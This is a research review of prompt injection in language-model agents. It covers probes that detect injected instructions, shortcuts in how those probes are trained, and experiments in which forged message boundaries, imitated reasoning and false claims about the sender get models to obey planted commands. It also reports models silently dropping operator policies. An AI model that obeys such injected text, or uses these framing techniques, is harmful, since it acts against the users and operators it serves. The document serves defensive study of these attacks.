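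Software compares the probe's reading with the true label, so this detector works only if the reading is wrong when the model is wrong. A tamper-proof probe would label every token of a web page "tool", regardless of the page's content, and the detector would never flag anything.

Edelman and colleagues tested the classifier on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, two models with downloadable weights. For both, it caught over 99% of role-spoofing injections with no false alarms. The clean cases came from 2,156 runs and conversations in three sources. If these are independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.14%, or about 1,400 false alarms a day for an assistant that reads a million clean pages daily.

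They also tried simply asking the model who had sent a given passage. Over 1,000 conversations, this caught every injection. But when the planted text also told the model to attribute everything to a tool, it caught none with Gemma and 25% with Qwen. The probes caught every injection with or without that instruction. However, the instruction targets the model's answers, and text that an attacker optimises against the probe itself is a harder test.

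The 99% figure covers only injections that worked. Edelman and colleagues ran each injection eight times and excluded those that never worked, reasoning that a detector can safely miss an attack that has no effect on the model. This filter removed 46% of the injected runs for Gemma and 4% for Qwen in their own simulated tasks. The detector also can't catch cases where a model correctly represents a passage as tool output but follows its instructions anyway.

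Three other kinds of linear probe did worse on the same tests. Edelman and colleagues fitted more than 100 versions of the probes that Ye and colleagues designed, and even the best caught fewer injections at low false-alarm rates. They also trained probes directly on injected and clean conversations. These caught fewer injections at those rates too, and the ones trained without examples of forged message boundaries did worst. The direct probes may have done worse partly because they had less data. They were trained on 16 tokens from each of only 800 conversations, which is less than 1% of the vectors available to the random-token probes.

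### Matched negatives

Kale and Vishwanath train a probe to detect whether an agent has just read text that asks it to do something other than what its user requested. The probe uses one hidden state per decision, taken at the last token before the agent's reply. Its label marks exposure to an injection, so it does not measure privilege level directly. The shortcuts they found could also mislead any other classifier that reads hidden states from conversations.

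Kale and Vishwanath took their data from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, an office workspace, the messaging service Slack and a travel booking site. In each run, an agent works through a user's task while a file, email or message in the application may contain an attacker's task. They collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Each run either used one of six fixed attack templates or contained no attack.

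Dong and colleagues had earlier trained probes on AgentDojo and reported an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 on held-out data. In the standard method, the positive examples are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the negatives are all other moments in the same attacked runs. The two groups also differ in timing and length, because injections tend to arrive at predictable steps and make the tool output longer.

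To measure how much position and length matter, Kale and Vishwanath fitted a classifier to seven numbers, without access to the model or the words. Four described the position in the conversation, such as the step number and the count of tool outputs, and three gave the lengths of the prompt and the tool outputs. The classifier's AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in the applications it was trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The standard probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. Position alone gave an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86. Testing on new applications did not expose the shortcut of using position and length, because AgentDojo inserts injections in much the same way in every application.

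They then built test cases that the shortcuts would get wrong. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the file with the bill also contains a block of text that is falsely attributed to the user and requests a transfer to a stranger. The *clean twin* of this attack is the same moment in a run where the file contains only the bill. A *harmless look-alike* keeps the block, with its formatting and the user's name, but replaces the request with a notice that a meeting has moved. A third case has a plain instruction to a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop. The classifier should flag none of these three cases, but it should flag a plain-text attack, which has the attacker's request without the formatting.

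For four of the models, Kale and Vishwanath inserted each injection into its paired clean run to check how closely the two runs otherwise matched. In 85–89% of pairs, the result matched the attacked prompt token for token.

At the default probability threshold of 0.5, the standard probes flagged most of the harmless cases. Kale and Vishwanath then trained a logistic regression with *matched negatives*, which are harmless examples that resemble the attacks in everything except the malicious request. For each training attack in one of the six templates, they added its clean twin and a look-alike. They also added the remaining moments of the clean runs, plus plain-text attacks as positives, so that formatting would no longer predict the label. There were about a tenth as many new negatives as old ones. To separate the effect of the data from that of the classifier, they also fitted the same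 logistic regression to the standard data. The table gives medians over the six models.

| Probe | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Plain-text attacks flagged | AUROC, attack against twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Applications seen in training* | | | | | |
| Standard probe | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 0.87 |
| Logistic regression, standard data | 59% | 95% | 81% | 97% | 0.92 |
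| Logistic regression, matched negatives | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% | 0.98 |
| *New applications* | | | | | |
| Standard probe | 70% | 94% | 82% | 95% | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression, standard data | 39% | 81% | 58% | 89% | 0.91 |
| Logistic regression, matched negatives | 6% | 10% | 15% | 58% | 0.92 |

Changing only the data cut false alarms in familiar applications from 41–80% to 4–27% on clean twins, depending on the model, and from 92–98% to 3–16% on look-alikes. The standard evaluation had given all three probes an AUROC near 1.00, so it could not have revealed the false alarms or the improvement.

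Each addition corrected one shortcut. Adding only clean twins to the training data reduced false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the runs reduced them only to 45%. Adding only look-alikes reduced false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the probe still flagged many twins. The correction for formatting carried over only partly to other templates. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two templates that had no look-alikes in the training data, the probe still flagged 49% of the notices in familiar applications.

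Comparing a conversation with itself is an older idea. TaskTracker, a detector that Abdelnabi and colleagues described in 2025, looks for an agent drifting from its task by subtracting the hidden state before the model reads outside text from the hidden state afterwards:

$$\Delta h = h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}}.$$

Kale and Vishwanath note that this subtraction holds the conversation fixed. It should cancel much of what the two hidden states have in common, such as the user's request. It may not handle look-alikes, which are harmless blocks formatted like an attack, because reading one also changes the hidden state.

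### Weaker detection in new applications

When Kale and Vishwanath trained the probe on two applications and tested it on the other two, false alarms stayed low but it missed more attacks. At the default threshold of 0.5, it flagged 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probe. This is partly because its scores are lower overall in unfamiliar applications, which makes the threshold stricter. It still separated plain-text attacks from their twins better than the standard probe, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78.

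Results also varied by model. At a threshold where 5% of clean twins raise an alarm, matched negatives increased the share of attacks caught from 30% to 82% for Gemma-4-31B and from 78% to 96% for Qwen3-8B. They made no difference for gpt-oss-20b, and two models from NVIDIA did slightly worse with them. For Qwen3.5-9B, both probes were weak, catching 23% and 31% of attacks. Training on three applications instead of two did not help.

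The attacks that matter to someone running an agent are those the agent would fall for. With a threshold that flags 1% of the normal tool outputs in the training applications, the new probe caught a median of 95% of these attacks in familiar applications, and the standard probe caught 79%. But logistic regression on the standard data caught 91%, so most of the gain came from changing the classifier. In new applications, the new probe caught 82% and the standard probe 80%. When Kale and Vishwanath instead set the threshold on the new application's own traffic, the standard probe caught 87% and the new probe 74%. Such a strict threshold is above the scores of most clean twins, so these results don't reveal the shortcut.

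The main benefit of matched negatives is therefore the money saved on follow-up checks. A cheap probe usually passes the outputs it flags to a slower check, for example by a second language model. In familiar applications where 1% of tool outputs contain an attack, the standard probe at the default threshold would send 315,000 of every million outputs to that check, and the new probe would send 74,000. At one second per output, the checks would take about 88 hours with the standard probe and 21 hours with the new one.

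The probes may be reading information that is also available in the text itself. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on counts of words and word pairs in the latest tool output, and it separated attacks from their matched negatives with an AUROC of 0.99 in both familiar and new applications. AgentDojo's attacks repeat the same phrases, and each application has only one attacker account, which makes attacks easy to recognize from wording alone. The probe did have one practical advantage. With a threshold carried over from the training applications, it caught 82% of successful attacks in new ones, while the word-count classifier caught 38%.

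### Probes in deployed products

Anthropic gives the clearest account from a developer in its system card for Claude Opus 5, the report it published with the model in July 2026. In many of its products, Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag content that resembles an injected instruction. Edelman and colleagues describe them as linear probes, but Anthropic does not explain how it built or trained them in the card's section on prompt injection.

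That section does report attack success rates with and without the probes. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. When Opus 5 reasoned before acting, the probes reduced the success rate from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack from 13 to 4. The rate for the older Opus 4.8, without reasoning, fell from 17.44% to 4.11%. The rate for Claude Mythos 5 barely changed, from 0.45% to 0.41%.

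The probes helped less when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. With reasoning, the attack success rate fell from 0.54% to 0.25% for Opus 5 and from 7.14% to 5.11% for Opus 4.8. Without reasoning, Opus 5 had one more successful attack out of 2,800 with the probes on than with them off, which Anthropic attributes to noise. The coding and computer-use figures imply that the probes stopped between almost none and about three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. That is well below the 95% that Kale and Vishwanath measured in familiar applications, though their attacks were fixed templates, while Anthropic's attacker had learned from earlier attempts.

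No attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic combined the probes with a separate classifier that blocks dangerous actions in the model's output, so the result cannot be attributed to the probes alone. Without either safeguard, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of the scenarios when the model reasoned first and in 15 when it did not.

An operator also has to decide what a flag should trigger. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, point out that refusing every flagged input also blocks the user's legitimate task, even when the model would have ignored the planted command. They train one linear probe to detect an injection and another to predict whether the model will obey it. Both read attention instead of hidden states. For each attention head, the input is the share of attention that goes to the developer's instructions and not to the outside data,

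$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{instructions}}}{S_{\text{instructions}} + S_{\text{data}} + \epsilon},$$

where each $S$ is the total attention on that part of the prompt and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The system refuses only if both probes raise an alarm. Across four tasks and six open models, Qin and colleagues report near-perfect detection of injections and far fewer unnecessary refusals.

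Anthropic reports how many attacks its probes stop, but not how many harmless emails and web pages they flag.

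## What models use to decide who is speaking

A message's role tag, writing style and position normally all indicate the same speaker. To find out which of them a model relies on, researchers have to make them conflict, for example by putting a user's request inside a tool message. The models in these experiments use only their usual chat format, with no added trust label.

### Style against the role tag

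Ye and colleagues ran their role probes on three versions of the conversation with gpt-oss-20b about tomatoes. With correct tags, the probes gave the model's reasoning tokens an average score of 85% for reasoning. With every tag deleted, the average was 83%. The third version put the whole conversation, including the reasoning, inside a single user message. The reasoning tokens still averaged 85% for reasoning and only 2% for user, and the assistant's answers averaged 92% for assistant and 1% for user.

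The result without tags is the most informative. The probe was trained only on differences between tags, so its high score on untagged text means that reasoning-like writing moves hidden states in much the same direction as a reasoning tag does. The probe must assign every text to one of the roles, even when none fits, but random guessing among four or five roles would score only 20–25%.

This is one conversation with one model, gpt-oss-20b, which is an unusually clear case. In an extended write-up of the work, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) report that a linear probe could separate user text from assistant text in every model they tried, but could separate reasoning text in fewer of them.

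The larger test therefore used user and assistant text. Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations from public collections, had each of four open models write its own replies, and then moved everything into a tool message. Under the correct tag, user text had an average user score of between 84% and nearly 100%. Under the tool tag, it still averaged 76–88%, and its tool score stayed below 20%. Changing the tag lowered the user score by only 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model. Assistant text changed even less, keeping an assistant score of 85–98% inside the tool message.

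Later layers did not correct the mistake. At most depths, untagged text scored between correctly tagged and wrongly tagged text, which suggests that the tag adds a small effect to the much larger effect of style. The four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the measurements do not cover the largest systems.

A short command buried in a real web page is a less extreme case than a whole conversation placed in the wrong message. Across 100 such attacks on gpt-oss-20b, the planted commands averaged 51% for user and 33% for tool. The hidden sentence on the insulation page would probably get a similarly mixed reading.

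### Removing the style

Ye and colleagues also tested whether style changes what models do. They used an attack that adds an imitation of the target model's reasoning to a user's message. A second model then rewrote each imitation to keep its argument but remove the phrasing and syntax typical of the target's reasoning. Across six OpenAI models, the average attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

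The probe readings for gpt-oss-20b followed the same pattern. The imitations averaged 79% for reasoning, higher than the model's real reasoning at 68%. After the rewrite, they averaged 29% for reasoning and 63% for user, their true role. Imitations with absurd justifications succeeded about as often as those with plausible ones (60% against 63%).

Some features of style affected the success rate more than others. Changing only the clipped, fragmentary syntax lowered it from 61% to 26%. Replacing one characteristic two-word phrase lowered it to 42%, and changing the pronouns lowered it only to 58%. The probe even responded to whether a word had a space before it. A word that opens a message has none, so it gets a different token from the same word in mid-sentence, and only the opening form raised the reasoning score.

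Closed frontier models now mostly resist this attack. Ye and colleagues think these models have learned to distrust text that does not sound like their own thinking. If so, they still judge by style and could come to distrust their real reasoning too. The write-up also reports that, even without an attacker, Claude sometimes writes text in its own message that resembles a user's command, then treats it in later turns as an instruction from the user.

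### Perceived role and attack success

Users have no uniform style that a researcher could remove, so Ye and colleagues varied the perceived role of a planted command by changing the text around it. They wrote 212 frames for the same command. Some stated who had sent the text, some imitated the message headers of other companies' models, and some gave no hint of a source. The researchers hid the framed command in Wikipedia pages and asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise the pages.

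The user score covered only the command's tokens, not the frame. Frames that named the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. A plain-text claim about the sender therefore changed how the model represented the words after it, even though the claim arrived in a tool message and had no authority.

Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Frames that name the user might simply be better attacks for some other reason, so Ye and colleagues fitted a model that includes the declared source. Writing $p$ for the probability of success and $u$ for the user score between 0 and 1, they obtained

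$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,u + 0.84\,D_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,D_{\text{tool}},$$

where $D_{\text{user}}$ is 1 if the frame names the user and 0 otherwise, and $D_{\text{tool}}$ does the same for a tool. Take a frame that names a tool as its source. If the user score on the command is 0.2, the predicted success rate is 17%. If small changes in format raise the score to 0.6, the prediction becomes 69%.

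The reasoning imitations gave a similar curve, with success rising from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest over 626 attempts. This curve is weaker evidence because half of the attempts were the rewritten versions, so much of the rise could come from the difference between original and rewritten text, which the researchers had already measured. Neither curve is proof that the perceived role causes the model to obey, since a frame could affect the perceived role and obedience separately.

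### Content cues and structure cues

Edelman and colleagues divide the cues about who is speaking into content and structure. Content cues are the style and meaning of a message. For example, a short request probably comes from a user, and a block of structured data probably comes from a tool. Structure cues are the tokens around a message that mark where it starts and who sent it. The correct rule relies on structure and counts only genuine special tokens as boundaries. A model could instead accept anything that looks like a boundary, and it would make no mistakes until somebody forged one.

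To compare the roles of content and structure, Edelman and colleagues gave models a conversation and asked whether the message containing a certain snippet was a tool result. In the content test, they merged several real messages into one, without any markers, and asked about a snippet whose original sender differed from the sender of the merged message. In the structure test, they filled the messages with random web text, so the words gave no clue to the sender, and inserted imitation message boundaries.

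Which test produced more errors varied by model. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely fooled by misleading content but was fooled by imitation boundaries. GPT-5.4 made errors more often on misleading content. Qwen3.5-27B failed both tests completely. The tests are not quite comparable, because Edelman and colleagues tried several styles of imitation boundary on each model and kept the most effective. They also warn that the results depend on how they worded the question.

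Edelman and colleagues combined both kinds of cue in their attacks on agents. The attack success rate alone would be misleading, because a model may refuse a harmful task whoever asks for it. They therefore compared how often each model carried out the attacker's task when the real user requested it and when the request came from text in a tool output. They ran this comparison on the office tasks in AgentDojo and on a simpler set of 24 tasks that they built. In the simpler set, the user's task and the attacker's came from the same pool, so that a model could not recognise the attack by its subject.

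| Model | AgentDojo, user asks | AgentDojo, injected text asks | Ratio | Simpler tasks, injected text succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% | 72.5% |
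| Gemini 3.5 Flash | not tested | not tested | not tested | 98.5% |

Opus 5 carried out about the same share of AgentDojo tasks, fewer than a third, whether they were injected or requested by the user. It therefore gave injected text roughly the authority of a user, and its low rate on injected tasks isn't evidence of resistance. The ratio of the injected rate to the user-requested rate was slightly over 100%, but the excess is within the margin of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed injected instructions least often on the simpler tasks but had one of the highest ratios on AgentDojo, so resistance in one setting may not carry over to another.

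These attackers could put any characters except real special tokens into the tool output, which some products would not allow. AgentDojo normally converts outputs to a format that escapes some characters. Escaping reduced the attack's success, by an amount that depended on the model and the format. Under AgentDojo's default format, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4, with a ratio of 86.6%, but not on Opus 5. Under a second common format, which escapes line breaks and quotation marks, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5.

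### Whether style alone decides

Edelman and colleagues say Ye and colleagues hypothesize that models determine a text's role from style alone. Ye and colleagues write that sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one, but style was not the only influence in their experiments. The tag had a small effect in all four models, and the user score rose with both plain statements about the sender and imitation headers (structure cues in Edelman and colleagues' terms).

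The two groups also ran different experiments. Ye and colleagues mostly tested text whose style conflicted with its genuine tag, and found that style can be enough to override the tag in those four models. Their results don't show what happens when the style is neutral and the boundary is forged, which Edelman and colleagues tested with random web text. Imitation boundaries around this text misled Gemini 3.6 Flash far more than misleading content did, but would have had no effect if the model relied on style alone.

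Style alone therefore does not fully explain how current models decide who is speaking. Even open models of similar size rely on different mixtures of cues. Gemma 4 31B resisted content-only attacks much better than Qwen3.5-27B did, which is the main reason Edelman and colleagues excluded many more of Gemma's runs when they tested their detector. More importantly, the two groups agree that models give too little weight to the genuine special tokens, the only cue that an outsider cannot produce.

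### How training can replace one cue with another

Edelman and colleagues suggest that developers may have shifted models from content cues to structure cues by training them against common injections. They tested the idea on a very small, two-layer model trained on an artificial language. They sampled the tokens in user messages at random from one distribution and those in tool messages from another. The assistant's reply came from a third distribution if it followed a user message and a fourth if it followed a tool message, so the model had to identify who sent the previous message to predict the reply.

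Training had three stages, modelled on those of a real system:

1. In pretraining, 90% of the conversations had no boundaries at all, and the other 10% had boundaries made of ordinary tokens.
2. In instruction tuning, every message had genuine special tokens around it, and its content matched its role.
3. In adversarial training, half of the conversations contained a message with the wrong role's content, and the model had to reply according to the genuine tag.

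After the second stage, the model was nearly perfect on clean conversations and ignored forged boundaries, but misleading content fooled it. After the third stage, which was adversarial training, it handled misleading content well, but forged boundaries fooled it. An attack that combined forged boundaries with matching content worked both before and after the third stage, with a slightly lower success rate after it. The model's attention shifted accordingly, from nearby content to the latest role name that appeared to open a message, whether the boundary was real or forged.

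A construction in the same paper explains why training did not teach the model to reject forgeries. Edelman and colleagues describe a two-layer model that finds the sender by giving each earlier token $j$ a score,

$$S_j = \kappa j + \beta\,\big(n_j + s_j^{\text{real}} + \eta\, s_j^{\text{fake}}\big),$$

and reading the role from the token with the highest score. Here $n_j$ is 1 if the token is "user" or "tool". The terms $s_j^{\text{real}}$ and $s_j^{\text{fake}}$ are 1 if a genuine or a forged start marker comes just before it. The small weight $\kappa$ favours recent tokens, and the large weight $\beta$ favours role names that follow a start marker. The number $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a forged marker counts.

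Suppose a tool message contains a forged header naming the user. The genuine header scores $2\beta$ plus a little for its position. If $\eta = 0$, the forged header scores only $\beta$ plus a little more, and the model correctly identifies the speaker as the tool. If $\eta = 1$, both headers score $2\beta$, and the model identifies the speaker as the user because the forged header is more recent. In training data without forged markers, $s_j^{\text{fake}}$ is always zero, so $\eta$ has no effect. The safe rule ($\eta = 0$) and the unsafe rule ($\eta = 1$) then make identical predictions, and training does not favor the safe one. In the toy experiment, pretraining even rewarded the unsafe rule, because some real boundaries consisted of ordinary tokens. The construction illustrates how this can happen, but Edelman and colleagues do not prove that training arrives at these weights.

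They then looked for the same pattern in Qwen3.5-27B. They fine-tuned one copy to answer correctly about misleading content and another to answer correctly about forged boundaries, and tested both on injections absent from training. The table gives the share of correct answers about who sent a passage.

| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on forged boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
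| Clean conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forgeries of Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forgeries of other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy became resistant to unfamiliar examples of the kind it had trained on, but gained little or no resistance to the other kind. A developer who tested only for misleading content would conclude that the first copy had learned to identify the speaker. Training on both kinds would presumably fix both weaknesses, but the model might then rely on a third cue that neither kind of example had ruled out.

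### Shortcuts in fine-tuned role separation

Other researchers had already found such cues in models fine-tuned to keep roles apart. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) first tested a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained on data modelled on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy. The system message instructed the model to refuse certain requests, and an added sentence told it to ignore that restriction. The model correctly refused 99.8% of the time when the added sentence was in the user's message. But it also refused 99.2% of the time when the sentence was in the system message, where it had the authority to lift the restriction. The original GPT-3.5 had distinguished the two cases better, refusing 100% and 74% of the time, respectively.

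The fine-tuned model had apparently learned to reject a familiar kind of suspicious sentence wherever it appeared. A standard test would not reveal this because it puts such sentences only in the user's message, where rejecting them is correct.

To study role learning without familiar attack phrases, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples. In each one, the system message set a task, such as classifying a question, and the model had to treat the user's message as data even though it could be mistaken for a separate instruction. They then tested the model on real attacks against a password checker. The share of attacks it resisted rose from 0–10% before training to 33–90% afterwards, depending on the type of attack.

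In some of the remaining failures, the model obeyed a user whose request, such as a grammar check, resembled the system instructions in its training data. Wang and colleagues therefore swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples. The model's answers stayed largely the same, although they would have changed if it had used the tags. It had learned which tasks usually appear in system messages. When Wang and colleagues added swapped examples to the training data, resistance rose to between 72% and 96%.

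The improved model relied on position. Real system messages often open with general remarks before the main instruction. When Wang and colleagues added such remarks, accuracy on one type of attack fell from 100% to below 50%. The meaning of the remarks might have caused the drop, so the researchers also inserted blank tokens, and then changed only the position numbers that the model receives with each token. Both had the same effect. The model gave special authority to the text nearest the start of the input and treated everything after it, including the main system instruction, much like the user's message.

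Wang and colleagues think these shortcuts are easy to learn because the genuine signal is weak. Only a few special tokens separate the messages, and models see little text in that format during pretraining. To test this, they strengthened the signal by leaving a gap in the position numbers between the system and user messages. If the last system token has position $k$, the first user token gets position $k + 1 + d$ instead of $k + 1$, with $d$ set to 256 or 512. Without any swapped examples, this raised Llama's resistance to system message extraction from 33% to 62%, but its resistance to attempts to force a wrong answer rose only from 33% to 37%.

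Ye and colleagues found a similar dependence on position inside gpt-oss-20b, which they had not fine-tuned. They removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted the model's standard system message, correctly tagged, 100 tokens in. Untagged text at the start had a system score near 100%, and the score fell steadily with position. The real system message scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it.

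These readings were somewhat related to the model's behaviour. In 160 conversations where the system and user messages gave conflicting instructions, the ratio of the system score to the user score predicted which message the model would follow (AUROC 0.74). The number of tokens alone was a weaker predictor (AUROC 0.59).

### Position, role and label

A system message normally comes first, has a system tag and reads like a policy. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) varied these three properties separately. The researchers wrote 1,080 scenarios with instructions that no single reply could satisfy, such as an operator's policy and a user's request for different capitalisation of the same field names. A program checked which instruction each reply followed. They collected about 1.9 million replies from 14 open models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. Most models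 ran both with and without reasoning, which made 26 configurations.

The effect of position depended on message boundaries. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models followed the first 72–95% of the time, counting only replies that followed one of them. When the lines were in separate messages, models followed the first 23–63% of the time, and in 16 of the 26 configurations they followed the later one more often. The preference for early text that Wang and colleagues found therefore does not hold generally across messages, and may reflect the particular examples they trained on.

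Placing an operator's policy first in the system message gave it little protection in the Qwen models. When a later line from the user, a tool or a saved note conflicted with the policy, the Qwen 3 models followed the policy 6–17% of the time and the Qwen 3.5 models 12–42%. The two gpt-oss models followed it 63% and 76% of the time. OpenAI trained them to rank developer messages above user messages, which probably contributes to the difference, though the families also differ in chat format. Including replies that followed neither instruction in the total lowers the gpt-oss figures to 35% and 51%.

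To isolate the effect of the role tag, Laddha and colleagues sent the same policy either as a real system or developer message or inside a user message that named the operator as the policy's source in a line of ordinary text. On tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the real system message did worse in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points, when the policy came first.

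This does not mean the system tag lowers a policy's authority. In these chat formats, tool descriptions also go in the system message, so the real policy was beside them, while the labelled copy came after them. In formatting tasks, which had no tools, the disadvantage disappeared in every configuration. On gpt-oss, the real role helped by 11 to 26 percentage points outside the tool and file tasks.

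The instructions were also short, usually a single line. When Laddha and colleagues placed them in more realistic text, including an operator's prompt of about 200 words, the policy's success rate on gpt-oss fell by 15 to 30 percentage points. In every configuration, no more than 3% of the replies that followed one side of a conflict mentioned the conflict or hedged about it, so users would rarely learn that a model had dropped an instruction.

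The two gpt-oss models followed the policy about 88% of the time when it came last as a real developer message, and 54–63% of the time when it came last as a labelled user message. Wording and order were the same, so much of the gap probably comes from the role tag. That is hard to reconcile with the result from Ye and colleagues' probe, which gave a late system message in gpt-oss-20b a system score of only 5%. The results do not directly contradict each other, because the experiments used different messages and gpt-oss treats system and developer as separate roles. But a model may respond to a genuine tag through some part of its hidden state that this probe does not measure.

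## Whether the model acts on the trust direction

Each layer of a model applies its own learned matrices to the hidden state, and a direction affects the reply only if some later matrix responds to it. Leaving aside the rescaling that real layers apply first, moving a hidden state $h$ a distance $a$ along a direction $u$ changes the output of a matrix $W$ by

$$W(h + a\,u) - W h = a\,W u.$$

If $Wu$ is zero for every later matrix, the reply stays the same however far $h$ moves along $u$, even if a probe can read the trust label from $u$ perfectly. The model might also use $u$ for something else, such as choosing how formal its reply should be. A probe could then correctly classify the hidden sentence on the insulation page as resembling user text, even though the model sent the passwords for some other reason.

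Researchers therefore change hidden states directly and watch the reply. Steering adds a vector $v$ while the model runs,

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Activation patching copies hidden states from one run into another, so that the model continues partly as if it had read a different text. If the reply doesn't change, the intervention may simply have been too weak. A positive control guards against this by testing a change that ought to alter the reply if the method works at all. If the reply does change, the intervention may only have disrupted the model, so researchers also need a specificity control, which is an equally large change unrelated to the hypothesis.

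### The argument from varied declarations

Ye and colleagues did not need to intervene on hidden states to argue that role confusion causes attacks to succeed. In comments on a later replication, Charles Ye, posting as charlescye, compared their reasoning to instrumental variables, a method from economics. Researchers who cannot change a suspected cause directly vary something that influences it and see whether the outcome follows. Here they varied the frame around a fixed command. The suspected cause is role confusion, and the user score is a measurement of it. The argument runs as follows:

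1. The command's user score correlates with attack success.
2. Either role confusion causes success, or success causes role confusion, or something else causes both.
3. Success cannot cause the score, because the model has not yet generated anything when the probe reads it.
4. A common cause would have to vary with genuine role tags when the text stays the same, since the probe learned from such data. It would also have to respond to plain-text claims about the sender, and it would have to influence obedience. Anything with all these properties is the perceived role or a component of it.
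5. Role confusion therefore causes attacks to succeed.

The fourth step is the one to doubt, because the frame itself could be the common cause, for instance if it also makes the command easier to notice. Instrumental variables give the right answer only if the thing that varies affects the outcome solely through the suspected cause. With one frame that names the user and one that names a tool, the estimated effect of role confusion is

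$$\frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{user frame}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{tool frame})}{E[\text{score} \mid \text{user frame}] - E[\text{score} \mid \text{tool frame}]}.$$

Suppose the user frame raises success by 40 percentage points and the score by 0.4. The formula then estimates that raising the score from 0 to 1 would raise success by 100 points. If 20 of the 40 points came from the command being easier to notice, the true figure would be 50 points, and we could not detect the error from the formula alone.

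Ye and colleagues' regression partly answers this objection, because the user score still predicted success after they controlled for the declared role. The score also predicts success among frames that all name the user. But in the regression, a frame that names the user has about 2.3 times the odds of success of one that names the assistant at the same user score. Either the probe measures the perceived role imperfectly, or the frame also affects success through something other than the perceived role.

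"A component of the perceived role" is also broad. A genuine user tag indicates that the text comes from outside, may be hostile and needs a response. If only the need for a response makes a model obey, the argument still holds, but a developer can't use it to identify which feature to protect. Ye concedes that the argument is weaker for attacks that imitate the model's reasoning, because rewriting an imitation changes many things at once.

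### A replication that could not settle the question

Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find weaknesses), repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b in 2026 using one consumer graphics card, and got results in the same direction as the originals. Mogford then tested whether the probe's "reasoning" direction controls behaviour. The test paired each of 16 harmful questions with two versions of an imitation of the model's reasoning, the original and one rewritten in ordinary language.

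Steering changed the probe's reading but had little effect on the replies. At a reasoning score of about 0.93, rewritten imitations succeeded 25% of the time and originals 75%. This looked like evidence that the direction correlates with whatever makes the attack work but does not cause the attack to succeed.

The positive control invalidated that conclusion. Mogford built a vector specifically to change compliance, from the difference between hidden states in attacks that succeeded and attacks that the model refused. Steering rewritten imitations towards success lowered their success rate from 25% to 19%, or one question out of 16. Steering the originals towards refusal lowered theirs from 75% to 62%, or two questions. Since a vector designed to control compliance barely did so, the failure of the probe's direction is not evidence about its causal role.

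Patching had a larger effect. When Mogford copied the hidden states of the rewritten imitation into the run with the original at three layers, the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 25%. However, a random change of the same size lowered it just as much. Mogford also patched only the four-dimensional subspace that the role probes read, amplifying the change until it affected behaviour. The result was indistinguishable from amplifying a random four-dimensional subspace. The attack seems to depend on a fragile internal state that any large change can disrupt.

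Mogford thinks two other observations count against the probe's direction. The first is that about 95% of the difference between original and rewritten imitations lies outside the probe's role directions. This is not strong evidence, because rewriting changes vocabulary and syntax in many ways that need not affect obedience, so the part that matters could be a small share of the total. The second is that the reasoning score stops predicting success once style is held fixed. This is not strong evidence either. Ye replies that scores vary too little within one style to predict much.

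Ye also agrees that the probe's directions are downstream measurements of the role feature, not the vector the model itself uses. The original team got some promising steering results early on, but they were not robust. The replication therefore leaves open whether role confusion causes the attacks to succeed, but it shows that a probe's weights are a poor starting point for finding a vector that controls the attacks.

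### Steering with the difference between two declarations

Later in 2026, other researchers tried steering on the attack that hides a command in a web page. They gave gpt-oss-20b two versions of the page, one in which a plain-text header attributed the command to a user and one in which it attributed the command to a tool. The command was identical, so they could average its hidden states at layer 11 in each version and subtract:

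$$v = \bar h_{\text{user declaration}} - \bar h_{\text{tool declaration}}.$$

The researchers added multiples of this vector at the same layer and let the agent work through its task. As the strength increased, the success rate of the tool-labelled attack rose from almost 0% to almost 80%. Steering the user-labelled attack in the opposite direction lowered its success rate to nearly 0%. They made 50 attempts at each strength, so the 80% figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. They also tested a random vector, with 20 attempts at each strength.

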